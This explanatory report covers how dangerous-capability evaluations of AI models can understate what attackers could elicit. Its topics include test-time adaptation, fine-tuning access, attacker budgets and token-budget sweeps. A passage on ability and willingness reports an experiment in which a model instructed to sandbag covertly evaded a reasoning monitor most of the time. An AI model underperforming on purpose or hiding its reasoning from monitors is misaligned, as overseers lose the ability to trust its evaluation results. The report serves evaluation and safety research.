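# Test-time adaptation and the measurement of dangerous AI capabilities

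## What a capability evaluation measures and what can change afterwards

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and often invite outside groups to run more. The results influence whether a company releases the model, who may use it, and which safeguards come with it.

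After release, people may use the same model in ways the evaluators never tried. They can let it work for much longer, show it the results of its own failed attempts, or in some cases train it further. Test-time adaptation is any change to a model's prompts, memory, tools or weights that is made while the model works on a task and uses results from the task to improve performance. It is one of the main reasons a pre-release score can understate what a model will later do.

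### From a threat to a decision

Evaluators cannot test the harm itself, so they describe a threat, pick proxy tasks that resemble its hardest steps, and compare the model's score on those tasks with a threshold. The result informs a decision about release or safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, contains a complete example. The threat is that the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical weapon, a level of capability OpenAI calls "High". OpenAI hypothesizes that such a novice would mostly get stuck on practical laboratory skill, which includes tacit knowledge (the kind that rarely gets written down) and working out why an experiment failed. It therefore gave the model four sets of questions about laboratory work. The threshold for three of them is roughly the score of an expert at the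 80th percentile. The threshold for the fourth, a multiple-choice set on tacit knowledge, is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
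| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

With refusals counted as correct, three of the four results exceed their thresholds, and OpenAI treats the model as High "precautionarily". It adds that studies of people working in real laboratories might change the conclusion. The classification relies a good deal on judgement. Only a few experts set the thresholds (12 for the unpublished protocols), and it is a hypothesis that success at answering questions carries over to laboratory work.

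Developers sometimes decide on safeguards without a clear evaluation result. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The company assumed the model could and applied the matching safeguards.

### Why a low score proves less than a high one

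OpenAI's experts set Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. They supervised for safety but gave no hints. The model had source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents, which are further instances of the model working on parts of the job. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts later found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. The model needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A result like this shows that the model can carry out such an attack. OpenAI cited such results in *Path to Astra* (2026) when it judged that the model had reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards.

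Had the experts stopped the browser test after a day, they would have recorded a failure, for the same model and the same target.

Some notation makes the asymmetry exact. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of. Let *s*(*e*) be the model's score under elicitation method *e*, and let *E*(*a*) be all the methods that some actor *a* could afford. The capability ceiling for that actor is

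*C*(*a*) = the maximum of *s*(*e*) over all *e* in *E*(*a*).

An evaluator tries a handful of those methods and reports the best score, *S*. Leaving chance variation aside, *S* ≤ *C*(*a*), because the best of a handful cannot beat the best of the whole set. The elicitation gap is the difference between *S* and the score that better elicitation would reach. If *S* is at or above a danger threshold *T*, the ceiling *C*(*a*) must be too, but if *S* is below *T*, the ceiling could still be on either side. A decision to release without extra safeguards requires *C*(*a*) < *T*, and the test can't establish this because it gives only a lower bound on *C*(*a*).

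OpenAI accepts this in the Astra card, where it calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and lists further prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs and different software around the model as changes that might bring out more capability. A few weeks earlier, in an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI had said that it tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". The lower-bound wording is more accurate, because reasoning effort is only one of several things a user can adjust.

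*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that evaluations often set a single modest limit on how much a model may read and write. A failure may then mean only that the model reached the limit. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a capability claim that omits the elicitation is really a claim about a test configuration. It also cites work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which better elicitation on certain tasks mattered much more than moving to a newer model.

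None of this shows that a model which fails is secretly dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that gaps in testing generally create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden capability exists. Some kinds of task benefit little from extra effort, and McFadyen and colleagues note that longer runs can even hurt performance. A failure is also stronger evidence when the evaluator had an advantage over the actor in question, such as a version of the model without refusals or a much larger budget. In the notation above, the evaluator has tried methods outside *E*(*a*), and *S* may exceed *C*(*a*). The reasons for failure matter too. Anthropic based its conclusion that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon partly on the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that took expertise to catch.

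An evaluator can usually give at most a probability that a model lacks a capability. METR (2026) reported that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

Successes also need careful interpretation. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in its training data. In one case, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor. A success therefore proves that the model can do that task under those conditions, but doesn't establish whether the task represents the threat.

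### Ability and willingness

The last column of the table adjusts for refusals, because Astra declined many of the questions. A refusal is evidence about safety training, but it is little evidence of what someone could get from the model by bypassing that training. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra scores 63.33% if its 16 refusals out of 60 questions count as wrong, which is below the threshold, and 90.00% if they count as correct, which is above it. Counting them all as correct is the most cautious correction. Excluding them gives 38 correct out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the threshold. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra's biological abilities, excluded refusals when scoring its own question sets.

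Developers can also test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. Anthropic did this for several of its biology tests because refusals were lowering the scores. On OpenAI's harder biology tests, using the helpful-only version of Astra made little difference. It scored 0.45 against the ordinary version's 0.42 on predicting which cells a coronavirus can enter, and 0.35 against 0.40 on predicting how mutations change a protein. Both versions scored well below the threshold on each test.

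According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Testing Fable with its safeguards on measures what the public can readily obtain, whereas a capability evaluation measures what the shared model can do.

For this reason, *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, assesses knowledge, resistance to misuse and the harmfulness of answers separately. Assessing knowledge alone overstates the risk, because a model may refuse to share what it knows. A high refusal rate understates the risk if the few answers that get through are usable.

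A low score could also be misleading because the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instruction also told the model to hide the sandbagging, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers. The experiment does not show that Astra would sandbag without being told to, but OpenAI concluded that it would probably not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

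### Four ways to get more from the same model

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets and that determine the model's output. The model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, most of which are short words or parts of words. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, and evaluators often count it in tokens. A token budget is the most tokens a model may use on one attempt. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way of working. An agent is a model running in a loop inside a scaffold. A verifier is a program or procedure that the model or its user can use to check whether an attempt succeeded.

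Suppose a library wants a program that converts the dates on its old catalogue cards ("c. 1890", "Spring 1923", "12.iii.1901") into a standard form. The library has 200 cards with known answers, and the program must get all of them right. The verifier is a script that checks the program's answers. On one attempt with a small token budget, the model writes a program that gets 170 right.

**More inference compute, with fixed weights.** The library can raise the budget so that the model reasons for longer, or it can run many separate attempts and keep any program that passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

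pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* is 5%, the chance of at least one success is 64% in 20 attempts and 92% in 50. A single-attempt test would most likely have shown a failure. Repetition doesn't help if *p* is zero. Otherwise, the gain depends on the verifier, because without the known answers the library would have 50 programs and no way to choose among them.

Feedback can change a model's prompts, memory or scaffold without changing its weights. The script shows that every card with a season in its date failed. The library's staff or the agent can then write a rule about seasons into notes that the model reads at the next attempt, add a calendar tool, or have one copy of the model write code while another looks for odd cards. A Princeton group has studied such loops on cybersecurity exercises.

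**Test-time training** updates a model's weights on the task itself. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model makes many attempts, each attempt earns a reward (here, the share of cards it converts correctly), and training shifts the weights to make high-reward attempts more likely. Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of hardware. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the load by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. For a 4,096-by-4,096 table of weights, a rank-16 adapter trains two thin tables whose product has the same shape, so it trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The updated model may be no better at other problems, but that doesn't matter to a user with only one problem to solve.

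**Fine-tuning beforehand.** Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen data or tasks. The library could train the model on thousands of other date-conversion problems before showing it any cards. This requires suitable examples and access to either the model's weights or a developer's training service. Because it requires no feedback from the task, it is preparation rather than test-time adaptation.

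*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the field differently. It separates extra computation from learning, and counts changes to prompts and memory as learning, along with changes to weights. It uses "test-time adaptation" more narrowly, mainly for helping a model cope with data unlike its training data. For measuring danger, separating prompts from weights seems more useful because the access required is so different, since anyone with an account can rewrite a prompt. The routes can also be combined, for example by using a verifier to filter many sampled attempts into good training data for a weight update.

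*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger when the signal used to check the work is better, with formal verifiers ranked highest and a model's opinion of its own work lowest. If that holds for dangerous tasks, adaptation should raise scores more in cybersecurity, where software quickly shows whether an attempt worked, than in biology, where finding out may take weeks in a laboratory.

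### Compute during the task and compute before it

A user spends adaptation-time compute on preparing the model or its scaffold before a task, and deployment-time compute while the model works on the task. If preparation takes *P* units of compute and each task then takes *c*, *n* tasks take *P* + *nc* in total. The preparation compute per task, *P*/*n*, therefore falls as the number of tasks grows.

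Anthropic's list prices for Fable 5.2 are $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those rates, an attempt that uses ten million tokens costs between $80 and $400, and fifty attempts cost between $4,000 and $20,000. If $10,000 of fine-tuning on a similarly priced model cut the attempts needed from fifty to ten, it would save $3,200 to $16,000 per task. That might not justify fine-tuning for a single task, but over four tasks the savings would exceed the $10,000 even at the low figure. An evaluator who reports only the tokens used per attempt would leave out the cost of fine-tuning and make the fine-tuned model look cheaper than it is.

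Niu and colleagues count an improvement as test-time only if it helps the system while it is in use. If the lessons first pass through a separate round of training, they count it as training. The library's note about seasons is deployment-time work for the first batch of cards and preparation for the next. The note can also last. Chen and colleagues observe that a revised answer disappears when the task ends and a test-time weight update lasts for a session, but changes to a scaffold can accumulate indefinitely.

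An evaluator needs to know how far each route moves the score, who could use it, and what resources it requires. A gain of thirty points that requires a closed model's weights and a cluster of processors is highly relevant to the risk from a state that might steal those weights, but almost irrelevant to the risk from a novice with a subscription. For this reason, McFadyen and colleagues want results measured at high budgets, to show what well-resourced actors could achieve, and at low budgets, to show what is within reach of everyone else.

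Developers' practice on this is uneven. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework half marks because it listed elicitation methods without relating them to the efforts of likely attackers. In 2025, OpenAI treated the safety results for the ordinary GPT-5 model as also covering its "pro" setting, which uses extra compute in parallel. By April 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.5 Pro separately in certain cases because it judged that the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards required.

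## Choosing the attacker and the budget to simulate

The ceiling *C*(*a*) is defined only for a stated actor *a*, and a test that simulates a student gives little evidence about an intelligence service. Before running a test, an evaluator therefore has to decide what access, money, and skill the simulated attacker has, how long they can keep trying, and whether they can tell when they have succeeded.

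### What each level of access permits

An attacker's access to the model determines which of the four routes they can use. In the table, an API is a connection that lets a program send requests to a model, and open weights are weights the developer has published for anyone to download.

| Access | More inference compute | Feedback to prompts, memory or scaffold | Test-time training | Fine-tuning beforehand |
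|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat or API only | Yes, at the provider's price | Yes (by hand in a chat window) | No | No |
| Paid fine-tuning service | Yes, at the provider's price | Yes | Partly | Yes, for the models on offer |
| Open weights | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen weights | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's own staff and agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the original training tools |

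A customer of a fine-tuning service can submit the task itself as the training job. In Google Cloud's reinforcement learning service, the customer's scoring code supplies the reward, and the service trains a low-rank adapter. A typical job uses dozens to a few hundred prompts, so it probably suits a family of similar problems better than a single one. The provider holds the data and the resulting model, and can inspect both. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a customer who pauses a job gets a usable model only after safety evaluations.

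An attacker can do the same things with open weights as with stolen ones, but a stolen model may be stronger than any the public can download. Either way, the attacker needs hardware. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Inkling 2 Small, a model with 594 billion weights from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. At two bytes each, the weights would take up about 1.2 terabytes, which would fill the memory of fifteen 80-gigabyte processors. An attacker can rent such machines, but not everyone who can download the model can run it at home.

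The last row covers insiders and the AI agents that a developer uses for its own research, since in some threats the actor is the model itself. The actors in the first row also differ in whether they have been vetted. Google sells versions of Gemini 4 for defensive security work only to approved customers, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

### Which leading models customers can train

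Most fine-tuning services on sale in late 2026 do not include the leading closed models. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve platform to organisations new to fine-tuning. It closed the platform to lapsed customers in July, and will stop accepting new training jobs from anyone on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

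Google, by contrast, is expanding access to fine-tuning, but only for its smaller models. It made supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) generally available for several Gemini 3 Flash models in October and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. In the same two months, Google Cloud announced four Gemini 4 models but did not announce tuning for any of them. As of July, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. In May, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed OpenAI's o4-mini as available to all customers and GPT-5 as available in a private preview. Microsoft's wider list of models that customers can fine-tune has probably shrunk since then, because it included GPT-4.1 models that Microsoft scheduled for retirement in October.

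Open-weight models are easy to train by comparison. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers supervised and reinforcement training of the Chinese model families Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Lineup* for its Tinker service already included models up to Kimi K2.5 in April.

An evaluator of a closed flagship model can therefore reasonably include weight updates only in the scenarios for theft and insiders, and leave them out for an ordinary customer. For an open-weight model, every scenario should include them. The assumption that a closed model's ordinary customers can't update its weights depends on the developer's product policy, which can change. Wei warns in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that offering fine-tuning or repeated queries greatly expands what an attacker can do. A developer that opened such a service would move all its customers down a row in the table.

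### Money, skill, time and a way to check

Researchers have simulated attackers with very different budgets. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker eight hours of computing time on one high-end processor, which cost less than $36. They deliberately chose a very small budget to find out how much an attacker could do with it. Training runs that update a model's weights on a single problem have cost around $500, and OpenAI has simulated an attacker with a seven-figure budget.

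The number of attempts is also part of the budget, and evaluators set it differently. In the cybersecurity evaluations that Wei and colleagues compared, OpenAI reported the chance of success within 12 attempts for its o3 and o4-mini models, Anthropic used 30 attempts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the British and American government institutes used 10 for o1. A model that solves a task once in twenty tries on average has a 40% chance of solving it within 10 attempts, 46% within 12 and 79% within 30. Comparing results across developers without adjusting for the number of attempts would therefore be a mistake.

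Prices also affect which route an attacker with limited money would choose. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists the price of running a tuned model as 1.5 times that of the original. Even if training were free, tuning would save money only if it cut the tokens needed per task by more than a third. Microsoft automatically pauses reinforcement fine-tuning jobs at $5,000, but the customer can resume them and keep paying, so the pause doesn't cap an attacker's spending.

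Skill used to be the stronger barrier to changing a model's weights, but that barrier is weakening. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that such training once required an infrastructure team and a supply of processors, and that the lab's service now requires only a few lines of code. In February 2026, AWS extended reinforcement training on its Bedrock service to open-weight models, pitching it to customers without "deep machine learning expertise". A model can also do the work. 智东西 reports that Inkling 2 Small wrote its own tests, prepared data, compared training recipes, corrected errors and finished fine-tuning a small Qwen model in 4 hours 17 minutes, at a cost of $426. The tuned model's prediction error on unseen data fell by about 15%. That is a modest gain on a model with only four billion weights, far from teaching a large model a dangerous skill. Still, evaluators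 who assume that unskilled attackers can't fine-tune should recheck that assumption for each release.

Evaluators usually work to a release date, while an attacker can go on for months and adopt better methods as other people publish them. An attacker who can wait may also pay less. Google charges half price for calls to some Gemini 4 models if the customer lets them wait for spare capacity, with a target of 24 hours.

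Tuning services supply the training but generally leave the customer to define success, so an attacker who uses one needs a way to tell whether the model's answers are right. This is easier in cybersecurity, where the target itself often shows whether an attack worked, than in biology. A test can easily overstate what attackers could do if it gives the simulated attacker the answer key. The key is fair where real attackers would know that they had succeeded, but in biology it may provide a check that they would not have.

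An evaluator must also decide how much outside help to allow the attacker. Wei and colleagues allowed none, so that they could tell how much of the danger came from the model under test rather than from expert advice or a stronger model. The restriction suits that purpose, but it makes their attacker weaker than a real one, who could add web browsing or rewrite prompts by hand.

### Targets that allow only one attempt

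An attacker gains little from having fifty attempts if the first failure locks the account. Wei and colleagues call a target *stateful* if it keeps the effects of earlier actions and nobody can reset it exactly. Their example is a login page that blocks an account after several wrong passwords. With a *non-stateful* target, the attacker can start again by restoring it or using an identical copy, as with a program file on the attacker's own computer.

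Which adaptations matter depends on whether the target is stateful. An attacker can sample repeatedly against a non-stateful target and rewrite the prompt after each failure. A stateful target allows only one attempt, so the attacker has no failed run to learn from. Extra steps within that attempt also help less, because the agent can't undo a bad move.

An attacker who gets only one real attempt can still prepare by studying the target, building an imitation of it, and improving the model or scaffold on the imitation. Wei and colleagues represented this by improving their agent on one set of exercises and testing it on another. They scored stateful targets by the chance of success on a single attempt, and non-stateful targets by the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. Preparation tends to need more compute than retrying, because the attacker has to collect practice tasks and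 check repeatedly that each change is an improvement. On a small budget, most of the added risk is therefore to targets that allow retries.

Many targets fall between those that allow repeated attempts and those that allow only one. Anyone can install a copy of a common browser and practise on it, but the copy may differ from the real target, as Astra's did in OpenAI's browser test. An attacker who doesn't care which of twenty similar companies they break into has close to twenty attempts, even if each company allows only one. Laboratory work fits neither category well, because a failed procedure can usually be repeated, but each repeat uses materials and may take weeks. An evaluator who reports one success rate for all of these will overstate some risks and understate others.

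### Standing in for the attacker

After describing an attacker, the evaluator needs someone to play that role. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a method that uses a "bounding adversary". The developer replaces the untrusted attacker with a red team (people who attack a system to test it) that is at least as capable. If the red team fails at a suitable proxy task, the attacker should fail too.

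This is consistent with the earlier point that a test gives only a lower bound, because the method is used to predict what people will find, while the ceiling is the best that anyone with those resources could find. Let *F*(*a*) be the best score that actor *a* would actually reach, so *F*(*a*) ≤ *C*(*a*). If a red team *b* has more skill and resources than *a*, then *F*(*b*) is probably at least as high as *F*(*a*), so finding that *F*(*b*) < *T* is evidence that *F*(*a*) < *T*, even though both scores may be far below their ceilings.

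Redwood Research's example uses a red team of 100 full-time contractors to stand in for terrorists who act alone. The team probably outnumbers all such terrorists together, and its members are probably more skilled. The comparison should also include time. A hundred people working for two weeks put in about 8,000 hours, which would take one person four years, but they can't speed up an experiment that takes a month. The method accounts only for human skill and effort. A model that deliberately underperforms could mislead even an excellent red team, so Redwood Research treats that as a separate question.

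The method's stated weakness is that a developer probably cannot find a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community", which can work on the model indefinitely after an open release. Even a strong red team may not be enough, because once any outside group publishes a technique, everyone has it. Suppose 1,000 outside groups each have a 0.1% chance of finding an important technique that the red team missed. If the chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one group finds it, even if every group is weaker than the red team.

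Redwood Research's partial answer for lone attackers is that the red team can stay ahead of them by reading the same published research. That holds only if the team keeps testing, so Redwood Research recommends repeating evaluations as methods improve. If a repeat evaluation shows that the danger has grown, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw access when the model runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of open weights.

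### Whether the cost of inference keeps attackers out

An open release would matter less if few people could afford to use the model at full strength. The philosopher Toby Ord makes roughly this argument in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). He writes that if performance comes increasingly from inference compute, someone who steals or downloads the weights gets them for free but must still pay to run them, which is the main expense. Richer users would then get better answers, and both stolen and open weights would become somewhat less important.

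Ord concedes, however, that the argument applies to people who want to run a model at scale, and that some of the worst misuse needs high performance on only a few tasks. Inference scaling increases the risk of such misuse because it lets more models reach the required level. The first version of the argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute. By that rule, 10,000 times the inference compute would be worth about 600 times the training compute. Many techniques available at the time stopped improving well before that point, so the rule can't be extended indefinitely.

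The concession looks decisive at current prices. A billion tokens cost between $8,000 and $40,000 at the list prices for Fable 5.2. Few organisations could pay the $80 million to $400 million needed to use that many tokens on each of 10,000 tasks, but a small criminal group could afford to use them on one task.

Prices per token also tend to fall, which weakens the argument further. If the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor *f* each year, an attacker who can afford only 1/*R* of today's price has to wait ln *R* / ln *f* years. In the first version of his argument, Ord said the cost of training a GPT-4-level model was falling about fourfold a year. Inference prices may well change at a different rate, but if they also fell fourfold a year, a hundredfold gap would close in a little over three years, and a $40,000 attempt would then cost $400.

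The price of reaching a fixed danger threshold falls over time, so high inference costs delay poorer attackers without excluding them. Ord could answer that richer users will spend what they save from falling prices on more tokens, so the best performance available at any time will stay expensive. That is probably right, and it matters for competition between companies or states, but an attacker only needs to reach the threshold. An evaluator who relies on cost as a barrier should therefore state the price at which the model crosses the threshold and how soon poorer attackers are likely to be able to afford it.

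## Measuring how performance rises with inference compute

To find how much inference compute a model needs to cross a danger threshold, an evaluator must measure how its performance changes with the number of tokens it can use. The usual method is a budget sweep. The evaluator runs each task with a very large token budget, records how many tokens the model had used when it first solved the task, and plots the share of runs that had succeeded by each token count.

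### Drawing the curve and reading its slope

Suppose a model makes five runs with a budget of 10 million tokens each. One run succeeds after 400,000 tokens, one after 2 million and one after 9 million, and two fail. The success rate reaches 20% at 400,000 tokens, 40% at 2 million and 60% at 9 million. An evaluator who had stopped every run at one million tokens would have reported 20%.

McFadyen and colleagues, whose June 2026 study for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers seven benchmarks, define the curve as

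*y*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *s*ᵢ · 1(*κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*).

Here *N* is the number of runs, *s*ᵢ is the final score of run *i* (on most tasks 1 for a success and 0 for a failure), and *κ*ᵢ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The last term is 1 if the run reached that score within *t* tokens and 0 otherwise.

The same runs supply every point on the curve, so a sweep takes no more compute than testing at the largest budget alone. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, argues that claims about budgets are most credible when the evaluator applies the lower limit to a finished run, because the model and the task then stay the same. One drawback is that an agent told it has only a million tokens may work more quickly than one told it has ten million, in which case the curve understates performance at small budgets.

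The curve can also be too high, because a run counts as a success once the model gives a correct answer, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues checked this on runs in which the model never found out whether its answers were right. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The lower figures are more realistic for an attacker who can't tell which answer is correct.

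If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested (the cap), the final score is only a lower bound for that method. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth by the slope over the last doubling:

*g* = [*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2).

Dividing by log₁₀(2) (about 0.301) converts points per doubling into points per tenfold increase in tokens. As a convention, they treat a slope below 1 point per tenfold increase as a plateau.

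In an invented example, a model solves 35% of a set of cybersecurity tasks within 5 million tokens and 38% within 10 million, the largest budget tested. Its slope at the cap is 3/0.301, or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in budget, so the curve is far from a plateau. We can't tell from the sweep alone how much further it would rise, because that requires extrapolation.

The convention is stricter than it looks. Five runs on each of 100 tasks make 500 runs, so each success adds 0.2 points. One success in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 0.7, and two give 1.3, so a curve counts as a plateau only if at most one of the 500 runs succeeds that late. With five runs on each of 12 tasks, a single late success gives a slope of 5.5. Evaluators should report the number of late successes along with the slope, since one or two runs can decide whether a curve counts as flat.

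Evaluators also need to say which tokens they count. An agent rereads its history at every step, so one that holds 100,000 tokens of history and takes 100 steps reads 10 million tokens, even if it writes very little. Providers usually cache the processed history and charge less for rereading it. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which gave four coding agents 100 million tokens per task, includes cached tokens in its totals. It argues that this doesn't affect the shape of the curve, because an agent can hold only a limited amount of history. Over a long run, the totals with and without cached tokens therefore grow in proportion, and the curve only shifts sideways on a logarithmic scale. This means that the choice of which tokens to count doesn't change the slope, but it does change the threshold in a finding such as "solved only above 10 million tokens".

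### Seven benchmarks under one protocol

The main experiment in the June study tested Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. These models were released between May 2025 and March 2026 and are several generations behind those on sale in late 2026. All six used the same simple scaffold, which replaced older parts of a run with a summary whenever the history exceeded 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but a separate model ended the run after three or more equivalent answers in a row.

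McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times under each of two feedback conditions. In one, the model received the same neutral acknowledgement after every answer. In the other, it learned whether the answer was correct (or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer.

The table gives the gain from the top of the usual budget range to the study's cap, averaged over the six models and both conditions. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget it covers.

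| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Cap | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | about 9 |
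| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | about 0.1 |

Per tenfold increase in tokens, scores rose more on TerminalBench than on Humanity's Last Exam, and all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the cap. The gain in points beyond TerminalBench's usual budget was tiny because the budget grew only from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens. The benchmarks on which larger budgets added little were SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, and on HealthBench every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

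The error bars on the two large gains are nearly as wide as the gains themselves, so an average gain of 12 points is a poor guide to what any particular model would gain. Some of that spread probably reflects real differences between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. But the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, and some of them may have been in the newer models' training data.

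Some curves are also flat because of how the models behave. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsolved runs ended because the model kept repeating its answer, even though it had tokens left. A higher token cap could not have helped those runs, though a different scaffold might have.

The study adds two sets of cybersecurity results that AISI had collected earlier, all with feedback on success. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag exercises, which require exploiting a weakness to find a hidden piece of text, with up to 50 million tokens per run. Five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. All ten models were still improving at the token limit in the exercises, as were three of the five in the network attack. The other two levelled off, Sonnet 4.5 because it made little progress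 at any budget and Claude Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps.

### Why AISI's July figures look so different

In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%, citing TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The June gains on the same two benchmarks were 1.3 and 0.3 points.

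The difference comes mainly from the starting budget. Public leaderboards for these benchmarks limit time or turns (steps of the agent's loop), and McFadyen and colleagues converted those limits into tokens. The usual range was roughly 1 million to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 0.5 million to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The June gains are measured from the top of each range, and the July gain is measured from near the bottom. For SWE-Bench Pro the two comparisons don't overlap, because July's ends at 10 million tokens and June's begins at 16 million.

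The units probably differ too. AISI also reported a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam for budgets up to 5 million tokens. This is probably a relative increase, because the June study found an average gain of only 11.9 percentage points over a wider range. The average score at the cap was about 42%, so a relative increase of 22% would mean a rise of about 7.5 points, from about 34%, which is consistent with the June study. If the 25% gain on software tasks is also relative, it would be about 13 points.

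Both sets of figures can therefore be right. On SWE-Bench Pro, an evaluator who stops at 10 million tokens would miss little of the models' performance, while one who stops at 1 million would miss a good deal.

### What feedback and repeated answers add

Letting a model submit more than one answer raised success on all five benchmarks in the main experiment. The gains ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Reaching 90% of the gain took three answers on FrontierMath and HealthBench, and 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam.

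Correctness feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each one was right and 9.3 points when it was not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 16.0 and 12.7. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded. Feedback also didn't shorten successful runs. McFadyen and colleagues think feedback helps mainly by keeping the model searching when it would otherwise have settled on a wrong answer.

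The 9.3-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is the more relevant figure for an attacker in biology, who has no answer key. Some of the extra successes with feedback may be lucky guesses, even though McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions to prevent guessing. In cybersecurity, however, results with feedback fairly simulate an attacker's situation.

### Cybersecurity results at large budgets

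In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular found that the usual budgets were too small for cybersecurity tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, extra budget had rarely changed results for earlier models, because they lost track of their work and recovered badly from mistakes. That seemed to change with models released in November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

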